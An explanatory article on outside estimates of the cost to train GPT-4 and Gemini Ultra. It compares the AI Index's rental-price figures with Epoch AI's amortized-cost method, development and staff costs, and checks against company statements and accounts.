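# The 2024 Estimates of What GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra Cost to Train

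## What the two figures measure and how they were calculated

GPT-4 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. Gemini Ultra is the largest model in Google's first Gemini family, which came out in December 2023. Each model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process that sets them. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and images through the model, and after each batch the computers adjust the parameters slightly to improve the model's predictions. Training at this scale takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Neither company has published an account of what the training cost.

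The best-known outside estimates date from April 2024 and come from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical survey of the field. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million ($78,352,034 unrounded) and that the computing for Gemini Ultra cost $191 million ($191,400,000 unrounded). The AI Index worked with Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models and chips. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch led the research.

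Both figures estimate only what it would have cost to rent the same chips for the same time from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers by the hour.

### What a training run consumes

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, in a training run. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

OpenAI is thought to have used the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia designed for AI work, with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Google used the TPU v4, the fourth generation of its own AI chip, which outsiders have mostly been able to rent but not buy. Google made it available to cloud customers in October 2022. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive On Google’s Exascale TPUv4 AI Systems* (2022) gives the speed of a full pod, a block of 4,096 linked chips, as 1.126 billion billion FLOP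 per second. This is about 275 trillion per chip, slightly less than the A100.

No large run gets near those peak speeds, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilization. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database, gives 30 to 50% as the typical range for large runs. At a third of its peak speed, a single A100 would take about 6,400 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4.

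Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. A training run's chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the number of hours, including time lost to breakdowns and restarts. Google wrote in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), that better recovery from failures had raised the productive share of its largest training job's time from 85% to 97%.

The Index's figures cover the final training run, which Epoch AI defines as the run that directly produced the released version of a model. They exclude the cost of earlier experiments and failed attempts.

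### The rental-price method

The formula behind a rental-price estimate has two terms:

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours of the final training run

To apply it, Epoch began with its database of notable models and kept those released since September 2015 whose training compute was above the median for a two-year window around their release. That left 138 models, and Epoch found enough information to make an estimate for 48 of them. It took the type and number of chips, the training time and the utilization from papers, press releases and technical reports where it could.

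Prices came from old versions of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud price lists, which the Internet Archive preserves. For each model Epoch wanted the price of the developer's own hardware at the developer's own provider. Six weeks after the Index appeared, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, described the matching in more detail: Google's models got Google Cloud prices, and OpenAI's got those of Microsoft Azure, because the two companies are partners. (A frontier model, in that paper, is one among the ten most compute-intensive at its release.)

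Cloud providers charge less per hour to customers who commit for longer. Epoch used the rate for a three-year commitment, even though a developer wouldn't rent chips for that long to do a three-month run. Cottier and colleagues asked providers for custom quotes and found that large customers can negotiate prices well below the public list. They judged the three-year rate to be the closest on average to what a developer would be quoted, even for a shorter rental.

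Epoch also used a rule to date the price, subtracting the length of the training run and two months of preparation from the model's publication date. The rule is less accurate for some models, such as GPT-4, for which it gives October 2022 even though OpenAI had finished training the model that August. Cottier and colleagues thought the exact date made little difference, since their price records were sparse and prices had been stable.

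Often the right price did not exist, so Epoch used the nearest substitute. It looked first for the same hardware at the same provider on another date, then for the same hardware at a different provider. If a provider had published no three-year rate, Epoch inferred one from the provider's other rates and its usual discount. If the exact version of a chip was not listed, Epoch used a more general entry such as "NVIDIA A100".

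Chip-hours can be missing as well. If a developer has disclosed the training compute, or someone has estimated it, the hours follow from the speed of the chip:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilization requires the most judgment, because everything else in the formula is either known or estimated beforehand. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) calibrated utilization on models in Epoch's database that have both a training time and a chip count. They found a nearly constant 27%, slightly below Epoch's typical range. GPT-4's estimated compute takes 37 million A100-hours at 50% utilization and 69 million at 27%. At the hourly price implied by the Index's figure, those hours cost $51 million and $95 million respectively.

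### GPT-4

OpenAI did not disclose how many chips it used to train GPT-4 or how long it ran them. The numbers in circulation go back to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which offered subscribers of the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis details gathered "from many sources". It was published on July 10, 2023, and the details were on Twitter within a day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Longport (2023) reported that they included about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days, a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and a cost of $63 million.

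Epoch's later entries match the leak closely. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from its database, lists GPT-4 with 25,000 A100s and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Morand and colleagues, drawing on the same database, used 57 million chip-hours, which is exactly 25,000 chips for 95 days, the midpoint of the leaked range. Dividing the Index's $78,352,034 by 57 million gives $1.37 per chip-hour, a plausible three-year rate for an A100. The rate may not be a round number because the Index adjusted its costs for inflation.

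The $78 million estimate and the leaked $63 million figure are not independent. They are based on the same hardware and nearly the same number of hours, and they differ in the price, which for the leaked figure works out to little more than a dollar per A100-hour. Epoch AI calculated its compute estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the training duration, so that estimate is not a separate check either, even though it implies a utilization of 33% over 57 million A100-hours, well within the normal range.

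If the leak was wrong, all of these numbers are wrong. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry, meaning one that rests on secondhand reporting. Its 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With price and utilization unchanged, those bounds correspond to costs of about $31 million and $164 million.

### Gemini Ultra

Google disclosed somewhat more. *Gemini* names the chip used for training and describes "a large fleet" of Google-owned chips across several data centers, but it does not give the number of chips or the length of the training run.

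The roundness of the $191,400,000 total suggests that it was calculated from round inputs. For example, running 55,000 TPU v4 chips for 100 days takes 132 million chip-hours, which cost exactly $191,400,000 at $1.45 an hour. These inputs are inferred from the total, and the 132 million chip-hours could also come from other combinations, such as 57,000 chips for about 96 days.

Other sources support the price, at least. The survey *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) repeats a secondhand estimate that Gemini used 57,000 TPU v4 chips for 100 days at a retail cost of $440 million, or $3.22 per chip-hour. On a later Google Cloud price list, the three-year rate for two versions of the next chip generation is 45% of the ordinary rate. If the same discount applied to the TPU v4, its three-year rate was $1.45 per chip-hour.

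The $191 million and $440 million figures assume nearly the same number of chips and days but use different prices. Both are arithmetically correct. The larger figure is what a customer would have paid at the ordinary public rate, without a commitment or negotiation, and a customer renting 57,000 chips is very unlikely to have paid that rate.

The number of chips is less certain than the price. Epoch's database lists 57,000 chips for Gemini Ultra, close to fourteen full pods, while the reconstruction requires 55,000 for a 100-day run. The difference is worth only about $7 million, but Epoch calls its hardware assumptions "guesstimates" and labels the entry "Speculative", as it does GPT-4's.

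To estimate Gemini Ultra's compute, Epoch combined those assumptions with the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It uses each curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would need to reach Gemini Ultra's score, then takes the median across all available benchmarks. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fitting in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error reached a factor of 5.

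For Gemini Ultra, the scores and the hardware assumptions together gave an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Over 132 million chip-hours, that implies a utilization of 38%. This is plausible, but it only weakly confirms the compute estimate because the hardware assumptions also went into that estimate.

For these two models, then, the inputs have quite different standing:

| Input | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
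|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | A100, leaked | TPU v4, disclosed by Google |
| Number of chips | about 25,000, leaked | 55,000 to 57,000, guessed |
| Length of run | 90 to 100 days, leaked | about 100 days, reconstructed |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from the leaked hardware details | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, from benchmark scores and guessed hardware |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.37, implied by the total | $1.45, reconstructed |

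### The Index's other estimates, and what all of them leave out

The Index charted the estimated training costs of ten models in dollars. The oldest is the 2017 Transformer, an experimental translation model whose design is used in nearly all later language models.

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | $930 |
| BERT-Large | Google | $3,288 |
| RoBERTa Large | Facebook | $160,018 |
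| GPT-3 | OpenAI | $4,324,883 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | $6,405,653 |
| LaMDA | Google | $1,319,586 |
| PaLM | Google | $12,389,056 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | $78,352,034 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | $3,931,897 |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | $191,400,000 |

By these estimates, GPT-4 cost eighteen times as much as its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3, and six times as much as PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022. Only the largest models show this increase. Llama 2, which Meta released in the same year as GPT-4, cost an estimated one-twentieth as much as GPT-4 and less than GPT-3.

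The estimated cost gap between GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra is less reliable than the gap between either of them and the models of 2020. The Index's figures work out to almost the same cost per billion billion FLOP, $3.73 for GPT-4 and $3.83 for Gemini Ultra. The total for Gemini Ultra is 2.4 times as high because Epoch estimates that its training used 2.4 times as much computation, and both compute estimates are speculative. If the compute estimate for Gemini Ultra were too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error for the benchmark method, its estimated cost would fall to $87 million.

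All ten figures exclude researchers' pay, the cost of acquiring training data, and all computing outside the final run. Cottier and colleagues use a broader measure, development cost, which adds experiments and staff pay to the cost of the hardware. An estimate based on rental prices is also much lower than the acquisition cost, the full price of buying the hardware for a run, because a buyer keeps the chips afterward. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, but he was not necessarily referring to the cost that the Index estimates.

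Rental prices include the cloud provider's profit, which a developer that owns its chips does not pay. The Stanford AI Index warned in its appendix that some developers had bought their hardware, so their true costs might differ. Cottier and colleagues called public rental prices less reliable for an individual model whose developer owns its chips or has a special partnership with a cloud provider, and for this reason expected them to overstate the cost of frontier models. Google owned the chips for Gemini Ultra, and OpenAI had such a partnership with Microsoft. The researchers' preferred measure, amortized cost (the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity), gives lower figures for both models.

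## Estimates from hardware prices, electricity and staff pay

Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortized cost of the final training run at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. Both figures are well below the rental-price estimates, in which Gemini Ultra was the more expensive of the two. The results differ because the researchers calculated the price of a chip-hour from what the hardware cost to buy, how fast it lost value and how much electricity it used.

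### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

The calculation starts with the acquisition cost per chip, which includes a share of the server's other parts (ordinary processors, memory and links between GPUs) and of the cables and switches that join servers into a cluster. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of three single Nvidia GPUs with those of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, and found that a server cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as its eight chips. They used the average, 1.64, for chips without a figure of their own. For networking, they relied on a cost breakdown of a cluster of H100s, the generation after the A100, in which connecting the servers accounted for about 19% of the total. Dividing the cost of the servers by the remaining 81% increases it by a factor of 1.23.

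acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × 1.23

Hardware loses value mainly because newer chips do more work for the same money. The researchers therefore reduced the acquisition cost by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a rate taken from an earlier estimate of how fast GPU performance per dollar improves. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so at this rate hardware keeps 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two.

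value at start of run = acquisition cost per chip / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

For GPUs the clock starts 90 days after release, to allow for delivery. For TPUs it starts when Google announced the chip. The last step is to work out how much of the remaining value the run used up:

amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the depreciation rate into a fraction lost per year. The formula approximates the curve of depreciation with a straight line, so it needs only the chip-hours, which outsiders can often estimate without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run. For a year-long run, the straight line gives a loss of 32% instead of 28%, and for a three-month run the error is negligible.

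Cottier and colleagues left chip failures out of their cost estimates. On one cluster of 384 A100s, one or two chips failed each week. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years, and Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty.

Electricity has its own formula:

electricity cost = chip-hours × rated power per chip × average share of rated power × building overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

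Each chip's rated power includes its share of the server's power. The researchers assumed that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPU servers 43%. They added 10% for cooling and power distribution in the data centers of companies such as Microsoft and Google, and used that year's average industrial electricity price.

### GPT-4's $40 million

The steps below are a reconstruction from the researchers' inputs and the leaked chip-hours, and they arrive at the same rounded total.

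| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of one A100 in 2020 | $15,000 |
| With server (× 1.66 for the A100) and network (× 1.23) | about $30,600 |
| After some 1.7 years of depreciation, to spring 2022 | about $17,500 |
| Value used up by 57 million chip-hours | about $37 million |
| Electricity, at 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | about $3 million |

Of the $37 million, about $18 million is for the chips, $12 million for the rest of the servers and $7 million for the network. The total comes to 70 cents per chip-hour, about half the $1.37 implied by the AI Index's figure.

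Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost $800 million, or roughly 25,000 chips at $30,600 each. The training run used up about 5% of that sum, because it lasted about three months and the chips had lost over 40% of their value on paper before it began. The $800 million is the better guide to who could have trained GPT-4, since someone had to pay for the hardware before the run could start.

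The least certain step in the table is the depreciation before the run. It puts the value of a bare A100 at about $8,600 in spring 2022, but the researchers' own price list has new A100s selling for $12,500 that year. Epoch AI's 2026 account of how it estimates chip sales uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2022 and 2023. Used chips sell for less than new ones, and a customer buying 25,000 would have got a discount, so the formula's result may be close to the true value. But starting from $12,500 with the same depreciation rate would raise the hardware cost from $37 million to about $53 million.

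### Why Gemini Ultra comes out cheaper

The rental-price estimate is higher for Gemini Ultra because Google used more than twice as many chip-hours at nearly the same price. The amortized estimate is higher for GPT-4 because Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU cost Google about $5,000, a third of what Nvidia charged for an A100.

The same effect appears in Google's earlier models. Epoch AI has published amortized costs, rounded to one significant figure, for seven of the ten models in the Index's chart.

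| Model | Chips | Rental-price estimate | Amortized cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | Nvidia | $160,000 | $90,000 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 | Nvidia | $4.3 million | $2 million | 2.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia | $6.4 million | $4 million | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | Nvidia | $78 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
| LaMDA | Google TPU | $1.3 million | $200,000 | 6.6 |
| PaLM | Google TPU | $12.4 million | $3 million | 4.1 |
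| Gemini Ultra | Google TPU | $191 million | $30 million | 6.4 |

The rental-price estimate is about twice the amortized cost for the models trained on Nvidia chips, which matches the average ratio that Cottier and colleagues report for frontier models. For the three models trained on TPUs, it is four to seven times the amortized cost. This comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the $5,000 figure.

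Cottier and colleagues had no sale price for the TPU v4, so they made two estimates of its cost and took a figure between them. The low estimate started from the cost of manufacturing an H100 cluster, $8,665 per chip. They scaled this down to 28%, the TPU v4's speed relative to the H100, then multiplied it by 1.48 because hardware was less efficient when the TPU came out. Subtracting the server's share left about $2,200. The low estimate leaves out the cost of designing the chip and the payments to Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs.

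For the high estimate, they estimated what a GPU of the same speed would have sold for. The result, $12,119, matches the midpoint of the A100's 2020 and 2022 prices, $13,750, multiplied by the ratio of the Google chip's peak speed to the A100's. That price includes Nvidia's profit, which Google doesn't pay. The geometric mean of the low and high estimates (the square root of their product) is about $5,200.

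The low and high estimates of what a TPU cost Google differ by a factor of more than five, and there is no reason to expect the true figure to be their geometric mean, $5,200. At that price, the formulas and the 132 million chip-hours inferred from the Index's figure give Gemini Ultra about $26 million of hardware and $3 million of electricity. The total would be about $14 million with the low estimate and about $64 million, well above GPT-4, with the high one. Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 would cost the same if a TPU cost Google about $7,300.

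The factors for servers and networking also fit TPUs badly, because both come from Nvidia equipment. Google links its TPUs partly with optical switches, and *TPU v4* (2023) reports that these switches and related optical parts make up less than 5% of the system's cost. That figure doesn't cover all the networking in a TPU cluster, but it suggests that the 19% share assumed for networking is too high. If 5% were the right share, Gemini Ultra's hardware cost would fall by about 15%. *TPU v4* also reports that the chip ran 1.2 to 1.7 times faster than the A100 in systems of similar size, although its peak speed is lower. A high estimate based on those measurements would be $16,500 to $23,400 per chip instead of $12,119.

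Later evidence suggests a lower figure for what Google paid. Epoch AI's 2026 account of chip sales estimates that a TPU v4 cost $1,100 to $1,500 to manufacture, including silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. Broadcom's profit margin, which Epoch AI puts at around 60%, brings the price to Google to between $2,700 and $4,500, with a median of $3,400. At the median, Gemini Ultra's amortized cost would be about $20 million. This excludes Google's own spending on chip design, which it has to recover from the chips it makes.

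Gemini Ultra's hardware probably cost Google less than GPT-4's hardware cost OpenAI, even though Gemini Ultra used more computation, because the price of GPT-4's chips included Nvidia's profit. But Google also gave up the income it could have earned by renting the same TPUs to customers. A rental price, discounted for such a large quantity, is a better measure of that lost income.

### The range of error

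Cottier and colleagues assigned each input a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges many times by computer, and looked at how far the resulting costs spread. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For models trained on TPUs it runs from 0.2 to 5 times. In dollars:

| Model | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million |
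| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $6 million to $150 million |

The ranges overlap almost entirely. If the errors for the two models are independent and roughly log-normal (symmetrical when measured as ratios), the chance that GPT-4 had the higher amortized cost is only about 60%. The Index's estimate of $78 million for GPT-4 is well within that model's range, but its estimate of $191 million for Gemini Ultra is outside the range for that model. Acquisition costs are somewhat less uncertain because they don't depend on the length of the run or the rate of depreciation. For GPU models, the range is 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4.

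Most of the spread comes from chip-hours, which the researchers thought could be wrong by a factor of three, and chip prices, which they thought could be wrong by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. An error in chip-hours would change the rental-price estimate by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two methods for a single model is more reliable than either total.

The assumed depreciation rate has a limited effect on the estimates. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Even a rate of 0.30, which the researchers tested as an extreme case, added only 30%. At a faster rate, the hardware is worth less when the run begins, but the run uses up a larger share of that remaining value, so the two effects partly cancel. For GPT-4, the hardware cost peaks at about $42 million, at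 a rate of 0.25, so a faster rate could not raise the estimate much, though a slow one could lower it considerably. Changing the assumed dates of purchase and training changed average costs by −4% to +10%.

These tests all assume that a chip's value falls smoothly, but the market has been less regular. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with the 38% implied by a rate of 0.14. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of Nvidia chips arrived. Rental prices have even risen at times. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year H100 contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a company training on its own H100s that winter may have lost no resale value. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's center for technology policy, argues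 however that rental prices do not support the long useful lives some companies assume. A chip is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than its output sells for, whatever value the owner's accounts give it.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of developing GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two older models, counting experiments and staff pay as well as the final training run.

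"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" assumes, on thin evidence, that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. Training the smaller published versions of GPT-3 took about 14% as much compute as training the largest one, which sets a minimum. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and an estimate for Meta's AI systems as a whole found half as much experimentation as training. With the median multiplier, the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development comes to $90 million.

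That may be too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They got 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, using figures the two Chinese developers published when they listed on the stock exchange. The three companies therefore spent about four to ten times as much on all research computing as on final runs. But these totals cover a whole company's research, including basic research and models that were never released, which Cottier and colleagues did not try to count toward GPT-4's cost. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the ratio in dollars is higher than the ratio in computation. The newer figures make the upper end of the 1.2-to-4 range look more likely than the lower, but they don't give a multiplier for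 any one model.

To estimate staff costs, the researchers started with the contributors named in each model's technical report. GPT-4's report lists 284. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full working year on the model, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%, and that a full-time researcher cost $330,000 a year, including company shares. At those median values, GPT-4's contributors are equivalent to 57 full-time researchers, who would cost about $19 million a year.

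Across the four models, staff pay made up 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and electricity 2% to 6%. Excluding company shares, staff pay fell to between 19% and 33%. If GPT-4's hardware cost of $90 million was 47% to 64% of the total, its total development cost was roughly $140 million to $190 million.

Staff pay makes up 49% of the estimated cost of Gemini Ultra, a figure that Cottier and colleagues themselves doubted. Google's report names 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI's, but the long list may only reflect a generous policy on credit. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that the 428 people in the lowest category spent about 1% of their time on the model, which adds up to about four full-time people. The doubt is therefore mostly about how much the other 513 worked on it. The staff share also depends on the price of a TPU, which is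 uncertain. Doubling the hardware cost would reduce the staff share to about a third.

Company accounts suggest a staff share at the bottom of the range or a little below it. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of that year. Staff made up 25% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both companies pay Chinese salaries, and the staff figures include people who do no research, so the comparison with OpenAI or Google is only rough.

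### Whose costs the two methods measure

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the objection that rental prices overstate an owner's costs. The objection holds for Google but fits OpenAI less well, since Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing even in 2024. OpenAI rented from Microsoft. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's 2019 investment included a large amount of credit for its Azure cloud, so OpenAI had brought Microsoft barely any revenue as a customer. The $40 million estimate is closer to what GPT-4's training run cost Microsoft as the owner of the chips. Neither method measures what OpenAI gave up in return for using them, which depends on the terms of the investment.

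Amortized cost also understates an owner's costs, because it leaves out the data center building, maintenance, the staff who run the machines and the interest on the money tied up in the hardware. By the reconstruction above, GPT-4's cluster was worth about $440 million when the run began. At 10% a year, interest on that amount for the 95-day run would be about $11 million, more than a quarter of the $40 million estimate. The method also leaves out the cost of chips sitting idle between jobs. Rental prices have to cover all of these costs, so they account for part of the gap between the two estimates, and only the rest is the provider's profit.

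The full cost of training GPT-4 to the owner of the chips was probably between $40 million and $78 million, if the leaked chip-hours are right. The corresponding range for Gemini Ultra, $30 million to $191 million, is too wide to be of much use.

Neither method includes the cost of training data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) values the human labor behind GPT-4's data at 300 times the cost of its training run, which would be more than $10 billion on either estimate. But developers almost never pay the people who wrote the text, so this is a claim about what they should pay. A full account of a model's development cost should include the smaller sums they do spend on licenses and hired annotators.

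## Checks against what developers said and spent

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, someone at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event asked Sam Altman about speculation that training the model had cost $100 million. He said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to Kundu in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Fortune (2024) wrote that he had "vaguely pegged" the cost. The Stanford AI Index cited the remark on the same page as its own $78 million estimate, without explaining the difference.

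Several definitions of cost would take GPT-4 past $100 million:

| What the figure counts | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run, amortized | $40 million |
| Final training run, at rental prices | $78 million |
| Hardware for all computing, experiments included, amortized | $90 million |
| All computing, experiments included, at rental prices | about $170 million |
| Development cost, including staff | $140 million to $190 million |
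| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

The $170 million is the Index's estimate multiplied by 2.2, the median ratio of all computing to final-run computing in Cottier and colleagues. OpenAI rented its computers from Microsoft, so Altman may well have been thinking of computing bills. At the Index's price of $1.37 per chip-hour, the total exceeds $100 million if experiments added more than 28% to the cost of the final run, which they probably did. But at $1.76 per chip-hour, the final run alone would have cost over $100 million, so the remark doesn't show that he was counting experiments. The amortized cost of $40 million fits his remark worst, but it is a cost to the owner of the chips, which OpenAI had no reason to quote as a customer.

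Google seems never to have commented on the $191 million figure for Gemini Ultra. Lazzaro (2024), in *U.S. tech companies dominate the generative AI boom*, reported it in April 2024 without a response from the company. The closest Google came was in February 2025, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, dismissed the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million as misleading. He said it seemed to cover only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost" (Fortune, 2025). The $191 million figure also covers only the final training round and is a fraction of Gemini Ultra's total cost.

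### Two models with known costs

Cottier and colleagues looked for models whose developers had reported both the computing they used and what they paid for it. They found two, OPT-175B and BLOOM, both openly released language models about the size of GPT-3.

Meta's training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the whole cluster, or $1.98 million. The rental-price method gave $1.5 million, 25% below that, and the amortized method gave $700,000, 65% below. If the researchers used the logged running time, their rental estimate works out to about $1,900 an hour. They suspected that either their hourly rate was too low or the developers' round $2,500 was too high.

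BLOOM came from BigScience, a research collaboration with a €3 million grant. Its final run took 1.16 million A100-hours, but the project also trained smaller models and ran experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues assigned it 37% of the grant, about $1.2 million. The rental-price method gave $2 million, which is two-thirds too high, and the amortized method gave $0.8 million to $0.9 million, which is a quarter to a third too low.

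The $1.2 million is itself an estimate, based on the assumptions that the whole grant went to computing and that spending was proportional to energy use. BLOOM's web page gives the value of the project's computing as $2 million to $5 million, and 37% of that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million. The amortized estimate falls within that range, and the rental estimate is just above it.

Each method came closer for one of the models, so the tests don't show which is better, but they do show roughly how large the errors can be. If the GPT-4 estimates were wrong by the same proportions, correcting them would change the Index's $78 million to between $47 million and $103 million, and the amortized $40 million to between $53 million and $113 million. The amortized method was too low both times, as one would expect, since it leaves out buildings, maintenance and interest.

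Two models are a small sample, and these two mainly test the price of a chip-hour. BLOOM's developers published its number of chip-hours, but the number for GPT-4, which is about 50 times as large, comes from a leak. A customer renting 25,000 chips may also get a discount that a customer renting a few hundred does not. Both models were trained on GPUs, so they don't test what a TPU cost Google.

### The half-billion-dollar estimate

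Yafah Edelman, whom Cottier and colleagues thank for advice on their paper, had earlier estimated that GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars. Edelman defined a model's cost as the money a company needs to spend to create it: the full purchase price of the hardware, plus salaries, electricity and other running costs during development, which Edelman took to last a year at most.

The most direct evidence was a leaked projection of OpenAI's expenses for 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other operating expenses. Computing, data and staff together come to $506 million.

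Edelman also pointed to how much money developers were raising. OpenAI raised $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reportedly told investors that training its next model would cost $1 billion. But fundraising is weak evidence of what one model cost, because companies raise money for years of growth and have an incentive to describe large plans. In 2023, Anthropic spent a total of $433 million on compute and infrastructure.

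As a check, Edelman roughly calculated the price of GPT-4's hardware and also got $500 million. Cottier and colleagues got $800 million. The difference seems to come from different assumptions about the cost of the equipment around the chips. Edelman thought chips made up about 70% of a cluster's cost, so a cluster with 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each would cost $536 million. In the figures that Cottier and colleagues used, chips are only 49% of the cost.

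Edelman put the cost of renting the hardware for the final run at about $60 million, slightly less than the Index did. The two estimates of the final run therefore roughly agree, and the gap between $78 million and half a billion dollars comes almost entirely from defining the cost differently.

Edelman preferred the larger number because rental-price estimates use the hourly rate of a multi-year contract, which Edelman compared to a mortgage. At $1.37 per chip-hour, a three-year contract for 25,000 A100s costs about $900 million. The Index's estimate counts only the 95 days of the training run, or about 9% of the contract's cost. A company that could pay for only 95 days could not have rented the chips at that rate.

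The objection to Edelman's definition, as to any acquisition cost, is that the hardware is still useful after the run ends. Charging the whole cost to GPT-4 treats everything the same chips do afterward as free.

The leaked budget also doesn't fit the definition well. OpenAI was renting hardware, so the $416 million was a year's spending on computing and data for the whole company, including work unrelated to GPT-4, rather than the price of a cluster. The two amounts just happen to be similar.

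### Final runs in company accounts

Budgets of this kind are more useful for estimating how much computing goes into everything except the final training run. The best attempt at this is Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
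| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For OpenAI, both the total and the roughly $500 million for final training runs are earlier Epoch estimates. Those runs include the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the totals come from the companies' stock-market filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They counted the models each company released in a one-year window that began three months after the start of the spending period, because a developer pays for computing before it releases a model. They then converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price, as the AI Index did.

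Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For most kinds of training, they assumed a utilization of 15 to 35%. The same computation costs 4.7 times as much at 15% utilization and $3.00 an hour as at 35% and $1.50. They drew from these ranges at random 50,000 times, each time using the same price and utilization for all models because they thought both depend mostly on the market and the period.

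MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that this model cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

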